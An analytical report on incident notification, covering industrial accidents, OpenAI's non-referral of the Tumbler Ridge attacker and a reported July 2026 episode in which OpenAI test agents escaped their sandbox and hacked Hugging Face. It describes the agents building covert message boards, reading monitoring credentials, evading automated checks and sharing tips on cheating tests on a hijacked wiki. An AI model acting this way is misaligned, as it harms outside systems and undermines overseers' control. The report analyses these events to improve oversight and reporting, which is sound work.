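Since West Virginia changed its law in 2009, chemical plants covered by the EPA's accident-prevention programme have had to telephone a state emergency centre within 15 minutes of establishing that there is an emergency. Officials then have 30 minutes from receiving information that affects public safety to warn the public. If these limits had applied on the night of the Bayer explosion and everyone had used all the time allowed, the warning would have come at 11:18, one minute earlier than it did. The law also requires plants to give officials access, on request, to the person managing the emergency, which might have helped more.

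In a 2015 federal settlement over the explosion, Bayer agreed to pay a $975,000 penalty and spend several million dollars on safety and environmental projects. It had already announced in January 2011 that its Institute plant would stop making, using and storing MIC, the chemical that neighbours feared most.

After the Marshall spill, the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), kept Line 6B shut until it was satisfied that the line was safe, according to its *Enbridge Spill near Marshall, MI*. PHMSA proposed a penalty of $3.7 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NTSB Report Faults Enbridge and PHMSA for 2010 Oil Spill* (2012). Enbridge's estimated cleanup costs had by then reached $767 million, about 200 times as much. A 2016 settlement with the federal government added $61 million in civil penalties for the spill. The costs of the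 spill therefore gave pipeline companies a much stronger reason to find leaks quickly than the fines did.

The NTSB issued 19 new recommendations, eight of them to PHMSA and one to national associations of fire chiefs and emergency call centres. Congress also passed a pipeline safety law in 2011 that led to a firmer reporting deadline. Since 2017, companies have had to notify the National Response Center within one hour of "confirmed discovery" of a reportable spill. Enbridge's own staff confirmed the oil at 11:41 a.m. If the hour had started then, Enbridge would have had to call by 12:41 p.m., 52 minutes earlier than it did, but the deadline would not have shortened the 17 hours before the confirmation.

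It is hard to tell whether notification has become faster, because the CSB and the NTSB wrote too soon after the accidents to measure the effects of the reforms. An earlier NTSB study gives some reason for caution. It found in 2005 that controllers were slow to recognise the leak in 10 of the 13 pipeline accidents it examined.

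## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

Chemical plants and pipeline companies must report releases that have already happened, but in June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had to decide whether to report something a user might do. The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. OpenAI banned her account but did not call the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

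OpenAI made its decision under its own policy. California's requirement to report imminent danger within 24 hours had not yet taken effect, and the courts have yet to decide whether ordinary negligence law required the company to warn anyone.

### What OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned the account but made no referral because it did not find "credible and imminent planning".

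The Wall Street Journal made this public on 20 February. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that, according to the Journal's anonymous sources, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence and about a dozen employees had debated calling the police. The Decoder's summary of the Journal report adds that some of them urged senior managers to contact the Canadian authorities. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town.

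People suing OpenAI allege that its Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the RCMP, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the company's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled the recommendation. No court has ruled on either claim.

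Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but the company said it found the second account only after the police had released her name.

| Date | Event | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI flags, reviews and bans the account without telling the police | OpenAI confirms |
| June 2025 | About a dozen employees debate a referral | Press report from anonymous sources |
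| June 2025 | Investigators recommend alerting the RCMP and leaders overrule them | Plaintiffs allege |
| After the ban | Van Rootselaar uses a second account | OpenAI confirms |
| 10 February 2026 | She attacks her family and the school | Police confirm |
| 11 February | OpenAI meets provincial officials and does not mention her | The province's account |
| 12 February | OpenAI asks the province how to contact the RCMP | The province's account |
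| By 20 February | OpenAI has told the RCMP about her use of ChatGPT | OpenAI and the RCMP confirm |

The attack came between 225 and 254 days after the ban, for which O'Leary gave only the month. OpenAI completed the first two of the eight steps from detection to action in June and stopped at the third, the decision to notify.

The entries for 11 and 12 February come from the provincial government, as Seek Your Sounds reported. The meeting was scheduled before the attack, and OpenAI's representatives may not yet have connected the newly released name with a banned account. The request the next day is more telling because it suggests that a company with hundreds of millions of users did not know whom to call at Canada's national police force.

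### A threshold based on judgement

In June 2025 OpenAI reported users to the police only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. To apply that threshold, its reviewers had to judge whether a teenager meant what she had written, whether she could carry it out and how soon. A nuclear crew can compare a monitor reading with a printed table, so two crews with the same reading should reach the same answer.

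A shift manager at a nuclear plant also uses judgement, but only to declare emergencies beyond those the table requires. No written rule at OpenAI required a call, so managers were free to decide against one. They also had no deadline for reporting and no outside authority to check their reasoning.

The requirement that a threat be "imminent" was probably the most damaging part of OpenAI's threshold, because a company that waits for imminence leaves the police little time to act. Van Rootselaar attacked at least seven months after the ban, so in June the danger was not imminent in any ordinary sense, and OpenAI may have applied its threshold correctly. The plaintiffs' allegation is consistent with this, since investigators could have found a threat credible while managers found that it was not imminent.

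OpenAI has a much clearer trigger for reporting child sexual abuse material than for referring users over violence. American law requires online companies to report apparent abuse material to a national clearing house, and software can recognise known images by matching them against a database. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026 but gives no figure for violence referrals. The best available number is 15 to 30 cases a year, which Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* takes from a Wall Street Journal report. Even at 30 a year, OpenAI would be sending about 8,400 child-safety reports for each violence referral.

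That ratio does not prove that OpenAI refers too few people, because possessing an abuse image is a crime in itself and having a violent conversation usually isn't.

### The case for calling sooner

A company sees only what a user types, while the police may know about the user's home, history and access to guns. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health, most recently in spring 2025. They had seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner, about a month before the attack according to a relative. A note from OpenAI on the police file might have affected the decision to return them. It is less clear that it would have kept her from the weapons she used. The RCMP said in February 2026 that it had never seized the main one, though a later court filing reportedly disputes this.

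Banning an account also does little to protect anyone outside the company. It cuts the user off from one service, which she may rejoin under another name, and doesn't alert anyone who could check on her. If a conversation is alarming enough for a ban on grounds of violence, somebody else should, at least by default, know about it.

British Columbia goes further in its lawsuit and asserts that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, but nobody can establish that. American prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiring with Van Rootselaar. They allege that the two began discussing preparations in November 2025 and that she asked him in January 2026 about attacking her former school instead of a mall. A call in June 2025 could therefore hardly have revealed the eventual plan. It could still have told the police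 that a teenager they already worried about was describing gun violence, which was worth reporting.

### Privacy, false alarms and people in distress

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that they also write crime stories, ask about massacres in the news and vent anger they will never act on. If users expect the company to pass such conversations to the police, some will stop having them, including people the chatbot might have steered towards a doctor or a helpline. OpenAI's lawyers reportedly argued for users' privacy when staff pressed for more referrals.

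The company has also argued that over-enforcement causes distress, for example when officers turn up unexpectedly at someone's home. Such a visit can also be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis. Because attackers are rare, most of the people harmed would never have hurt anyone.

Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom will attempt a serious attack in the coming year. Under a strict threshold, the company refers 20 people, 10 of whom are future attackers. Under a looser one, it refers 40 of the 50 future attackers but also wrongly refers one in every 100,000 other users.

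| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless people referred | 10 | About 5,000 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 50% | 0.8% |
| Future attackers missed | 40 | 10 |

OpenAI would refer about 166 harmless people for each additional attacker it caught. At four hours per case, the looser threshold would take about 20,000 hours of police time, a modest burden equal to roughly ten full-time officers worldwide. But if the company wrongly referred one user in 1,000, police would receive half a million useless referrals and would soon stop reading them carefully. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which error rate is closer to the truth, which is a good reason for the company to publish its referral numbers and for police forces to record what each referral led to.

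Much of the harm depends on what the police do with a referral. A specialist who checks a name against existing records intrudes far less than two armed officers at the door. The privacy objection is still serious, because even when the police only check records, a private company has reported somebody's conversations to the state, and the report may stay on file. That is a reason to send as little of the conversation as possible and to delete referrals that lead to no further action, but it does not seem to justify withholding a referral when trained reviewers consider a user a credible threat and cannot say when she will act.

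### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen its criteria before the attack. O'Leary wrote in February that "several months ago" the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and police experts to refine them. Reviewers could now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

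She did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. If OpenAI had reviewed those accounts when it changed the criteria, it might have referred Van Rootselaar to the police before the attack. Solomon asked for such a review in March. He wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

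According to OpenAI's April account of its process, trained staff first review cases, the most worrying ones are investigated further using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if the risk is imminent and credible. OpenAI has kept the words "imminent" and "credible" but now interprets them more flexibly, and it still sets itself no time limit. It also announced a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adults name someone for OpenAI to alert if they seem to need support. This could help people in distress without involving the police, but a user planning violence has little reason to sign up.

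At the request of Canadian ministers, O'Leary also promised direct points of contact with the country's police, so OpenAI should no longer have to ask a provincial government for a telephone number. These contacts would have made no difference in June 2025, when the company had decided not to call the police. Solomon replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

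### Proposals for Canadian rules

After meeting OpenAI's representatives on 24 February, Solomon said Canadians expected AI companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way" (Bloomberg Law, *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*, 2026). He did not mention imminence. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation if OpenAI did not change quickly. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) of McGill University urged ministers on the day of the meeting to bring chatbots under a revised online harms law.

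British Columbia asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that prosecutors could hold AI companies responsible for crimes connected with their products. In November, its departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, was still urging the province to press for them, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). Criminal liability would give companies a strong motive to call the police, but it would not specify when they should. Without a clear threshold for reporting, a cautious company might refer almost everyone.

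British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating. OpenAI has gone to the province's Supreme Court to challenge the commissioner's demand for certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### The lawsuits

Fortune (2026) reported that in April Altman published a letter in a local newspaper saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. Families began suing that month, and another 30 lawsuits followed in September. David Eby, then the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation. On 21 September the province sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco, accusing them of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. It is seeking damages that include the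 cost of a new school.

OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley on 18 November to dismiss all 41 cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, and one plaintiff argued that OpenAI had a similar duty. OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They also argued that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, and that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The last point is more relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen this particular attack than to whether it should have told the police about her.

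The company also tried to keep the conversations sealed, citing the RCMP's investigation, provincial privacy law and an American law on stored communications. Corley rejected all three arguments on 3 December. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice on making weapons.

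The plaintiffs must file the largely uncensored complaints publicly by 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Outsiders should then be able to better judge what information OpenAI's reviewers had in June 2025. On 17 December, Corley is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

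## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI saw a possible danger and decided not to notify the police. Five months after that attack, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its models had done this.

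The models were working as agents, meaning they could take long series of actions with software tools without a person directing each one. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

### Warnings from May to July

Most of the chronology comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Clock times are in UTC.

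| Date | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents reaching the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the agents, and staff let the test continue | 14 before |
| 4–5 July | The agents crash an internal server, and OpenAI opens a security incident | 7–6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | 4 before |
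| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | 5 after |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |

In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. OpenAI calls this an improvised message board. The internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around the time the agents first got out.

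The 27 June alert came from an ordinary cybersecurity tool. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Hacking tests normally set off some security alerts, which may help explain this advice, but the agents were attacking OpenAI's own network instead of the practice targets.

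Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the server. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 the next day, after finding that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, removed the credentials agents had been sharing and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

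OpenAI's restart resembles Enbridge's decision to turn its pumps back on at Marshall, where most of the oil escaped during the restarts. The entire intrusion into Hugging Face came after OpenAI's restart.

### Thirteen hours and nine days

At 16:07 on Saturday 11 July, an agent first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several clusters of servers. Most of Hugging Face's staff were presumably off work for the weekend.

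OpenAI linked the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July, about nine days after the intrusion began and roughly 17 times as long as the agents took to do much of the damage. The alert reached OpenAI only after 188 hours, and tracing it to Hugging Face took between 12 and 36 more. A legal deadline that started when OpenAI discovered the problem would have covered only the second, much shorter period.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know which model powered them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had taken any OpenAI data.

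The key alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. If the agents had used them to disable the tool, responders might have been unable to see what was happening.

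On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company needed the other's evidence to make sense of its own. If they had compared their evidence during the customer enquiry on 17 July, they might have found the link three days sooner, although Hugging Face may not yet have found the server name.

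OpenAI took even longer to stop the models. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of unreleased models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

### Where Reuters' sources and OpenAI differ

Satter, Seetharaman and Cai of Reuters gave a somewhat different account on 24 July, based largely on anonymous sources. They put the first contact between the companies on or around 20 July, and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf agreed, but OpenAI dates it to 17 July. Both dates could be right if Wolf and the others did not count a routine enquiry from a customer.

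OpenAI and Reuters' sources also disagree about how the company found out. When it first disclosed the breach, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had published its post, and staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18–19 July. OpenAI's later chronology largely reconciles the two accounts. According to that chronology, OpenAI learned from its own alert that the agents were misbehaving inside the company, but needed information from Hugging Face to establish what they had done outside.

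One of the sources told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether this was connected to the breach. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when asked what they were.

### Why the July responders did not know

OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant for agents to be communicating. They treated the episode as a server break-in, so they closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the machine. This erased the message board as a side effect, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

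The internal team had known about the message board since late May, and the responders to the June alert had identified it in their own investigation eight days before the July incident. At least two groups inside OpenAI therefore had the information, and one was apparently close to the people who needed it. OpenAI has not fully explained why the information went no further. Its report suggests that such behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that several specialist teams might each have understood only part of it.

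On 6 July, only a day after opening the security incident, OpenAI told JFrog, the developer of the server software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Companies have long reported software flaws to the firms that can fix them, but OpenAI's staff had no comparably clear procedure for reporting that agents were talking to each other and leaving their test environment.

OpenAI's technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should". The stronger wording seems fairer, because the 27 June responders had just established that agents were moving through the company's network and did not need hindsight to know it.

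### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI is expanding its use of monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. For the most severe alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm, and OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

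Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could hardly have called their alert a false alarm. If OpenAI had applied the rule to that alert, it would have had to pause the test two weeks before the intrusion.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute limit, a page at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by 12:33, about five hours before the actual pause and more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. However, both alerts came from ordinary security tools, and OpenAI has described the limit mainly in connection with the new chain-of-thought monitors. It would make sense for the limit to apply whichever tool raises the alarm.

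Thirty minutes is short enough to matter in an attack that took 13 hours. Pausing an internal test does relatively little harm, because no customers lose a service and researchers can usually run the test again. A false alarm does far more harm when it leads a pipeline controller to shut down a line or an official to order an evacuation.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the breach to tune monitors for its review. Automatic monitors alone may also not be enough. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that examined the agents' behaviour, found that the agents evaded automated checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented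 the Hugging Face breach*.

The company is also writing a wider escalation protocol. It will list which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and specify who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. The power to approve restarts might have been more useful than the power to stop tests on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the tests without anyone in charge having all the relevant information.

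### Who told the government

Hugging Face told the authorities first. In a post on 16 July, it said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not name an agency. A source told Satter and colleagues that the company had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it to the agents' role. The FBI declined to comment.

OpenAI's own notifications are harder to date. Business Standard quoted a spokesperson as saying the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. An anonymous source said OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. Neither named an agency or gave a date.

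| Government body | Who told it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement, including the FBI according to Reuters' source | Hugging Face | By 16 July; the FBI before OpenAI alerted Hugging Face |
| Law enforcement and other authorities, not named | OpenAI | Probably between 20 and 23 July |
| Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser | Not stated | By 23 July |
| White House, Treasury and Commerce Department officials | Sam Altman of OpenAI, in planned meetings | Week of 28 July |

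The entry for Kratsios is based on CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, in which a White House official confirmed that he was briefed but not who briefed him. A week after OpenAI had told the public, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that the meetings were expected, so they were too late to serve as an emergency notification.

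OpenAI's account of the July server incident mentions telling JFrog but no government agency. Its description of the company's response after 19 July covers dealings with Hugging Face, JFrog and outside experts, but also mentions no public authority. OpenAI may have notified one promptly and left this out of a technical document. An outsider can reconstruct to the minute when an agent reached a particular server, but can't determine which day OpenAI first told the US government.

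The delay probably made little difference to the immediate emergency, since Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own systems by 13 July. It mattered more for the investigation. Until 20 July, anyone acting on Hugging Face's report was looking for an unknown attacker with advanced AI, and could reasonably have suspected criminals or a foreign state. An agency that already knew about OpenAI's escaped agents would at least have had an obvious reason to call OpenAI.

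Fifteen states later told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena the same week the technical report appeared.

### The wiki incident

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had taken over someone else's dormant German-language wiki and written roughly 18,000 posts on it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The agents used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests, much as other agents had used the company's internal server (Fortune, 2026).

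Reuters made the incident public in early September, reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI confirmed the incident but did not say when it had found out. It denied that its lawyers had pressured employees over it.

OpenAI kept the wiki incident private because it had classified it as misalignment (model behaviour that its developers did not intend), not as a security incident. The Hugging Face breach went through the company's established security process, which led to public disclosure within a day or so of attribution. The wiki incident seemed to OpenAI like behaviour it had already described in its research, and the company had no deadline or standard procedure for disclosing such behaviour.

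The distinction has some basis. Nobody needed to change their passwords because of the wiki posts, and readers would soon lose interest if a company announced every odd thing its models did. But the wiki belonged to someone outside OpenAI, and its owner had reason to want to know who had filled it with posts, whatever OpenAI called the episode. OpenAI would have done better to ask first whether the agents had affected anything outside the company.

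Disclosing the wiki incident might not have prevented the breach. If OpenAI's leaders learned of the incident only while handling the aftermath of the breach, they could not have warned anyone in time. The earlier sightings inside OpenAI were more useful as warnings.

OpenAI was also slow to inform some affected parties. SiliconANGLE reported that in September, around seven weeks after discovering the breach, the company was still notifying parties its models had affected less significantly. The Standard notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after others had made them public.

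### The reporting framework of September 2026

OpenAI responded to the wiki reports by writing that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. It published its standards on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, which safety and alignment staff then investigate to determine what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish a report. The framework has three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

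| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify third parties | None |

The first two tracks could make disclosure much faster. OpenAI released six reports with the framework, and the oldest concerned an incident from October 2025, about 11 months before the release. Another described an April 2026 incident in which agents that were supposed to work only with local files used a public website to pass files to each other. Disclosing that incident in the spring could have helped other developers.

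If the framework had existed in May, the internal team had flagged what it saw on the 26th and OpenAI had chosen the middle track, the company would have aimed to publish by 11 June, a month before the intrusion. Its own security leaders would also have learned about the message board from that publication, if not sooner. But the framework lets employees flag a case without requiring them to, and the team might not have thought this one worth flagging. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the decision to publish rests with technical staff.

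The third track is much weaker because it has no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have belonged there, according to The Standard, though it is the company's most serious known incident. In practice, the company disclosed the breach the day after making the connection, faster than any of its new targets.

The same arrangement serves affected parties badly. Investigators consider whether the models have affected anyone outside the company, but the need to notify that person can move a case to the track without a timetable. It would be better to separate notifying people from explaining what happened. OpenAI could tell a website's owner within a day that its agents had been there, and take as long as it needed to explain why. Governments can be affected parties too, as Australia was in the case of its Medicare portal.

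### What governments can expect

OpenAI wrote the framework for public disclosure. Its targets are for when a report appears on OpenAI's website, so a regulator relying on them would learn of an incident at the same time as the public. A target of six business days is reasonable for a research report but far too slow for an emergency. The breach began on a Saturday, and the agents had gained much of their access before one business day had passed.

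OpenAI has promised much less about notifying governments. It is working on proposed mechanisms for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Earlier in September, it said it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on these issues. OpenAI did not say in either statement which incidents it would report, how soon or to whom.

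The planned escalation protocol has a similar gap. OpenAI says it will clarify who is responsible for decisions such as stopping an activity and notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but it does not mention notifying the authorities. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on critical safety incidents and external reporting, which may cover notifications the law requires. In the United States, that leaves much to the company's discretion, because Congress had passed no law on AI incident reporting as of September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

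Regulators can still learn from the public reports what kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI is seeing, ask other developers whether they have seen it too, and decide which events should trigger a private notification. OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, so regulators cannot tell from them whether the problem is growing. For that they would need the flagged cases that OpenAI decided not to publish, or at least a count of them.

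## What AI incident laws require, tested on the Hugging Face breach

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

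California's AI incident law had been in force since January, but the state apparently learned the higher number only by investigating. The law did not clearly require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach. Bonta instead sued under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### Who must report, to whom and how soon

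The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first American law of this kind. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

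Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes it as similar to SB 53 but with a 72-hour reporting limit. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law, the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds a requirement for outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

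All three states define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). An event that falls outside California's definition therefore falls outside the other two as well, and their reporting deadlines, however short, don't apply to it.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office without undue delay. The threshold is about 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has declined and must show compliance with the Act another way.

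| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (Article 55 and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Recipient | Cal OES, or another suitable authority if danger is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Limit | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
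| Clock starts | Discovery of the incident | Determination that an incident has occurred | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

The European code gives a company ten days to report a death and five to report a cybersecurity breach. The shorter deadline for breaches makes some sense, because the authorities may still be able to contain a breach, whereas a death is irreversible. However, a model that has contributed to one death may contribute to another before the company has to report the first.

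After the first report, the company must also send the code's required updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 merely allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more.

Even California's 24-hour limit is longer than the 13 hours the agents took to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face.

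### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, using the terms "weights" and "catastrophic risk." A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves, so anyone who copies them has copied the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

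| SB 53 covers | What happened in July 2026 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Agents took code, data and credentials, and nobody suffered injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Nobody died, and no known damage came near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody suffered injury | No |
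| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company | Disputed |

The third row sets a high threshold. A loss of control, which is how most people would describe the breach, counts only if it injures or kills someone.

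The legislature set this bar deliberately. A California Legislature bill analysis lists a 2025 amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". SB 53's separate whistleblower chapter still has a slightly wider definition, which includes the theft of weights even when the only harm is damage to property.

The fourth category doesn't require any harm, so it was the only one that might have applied. Three conditions must all be true.

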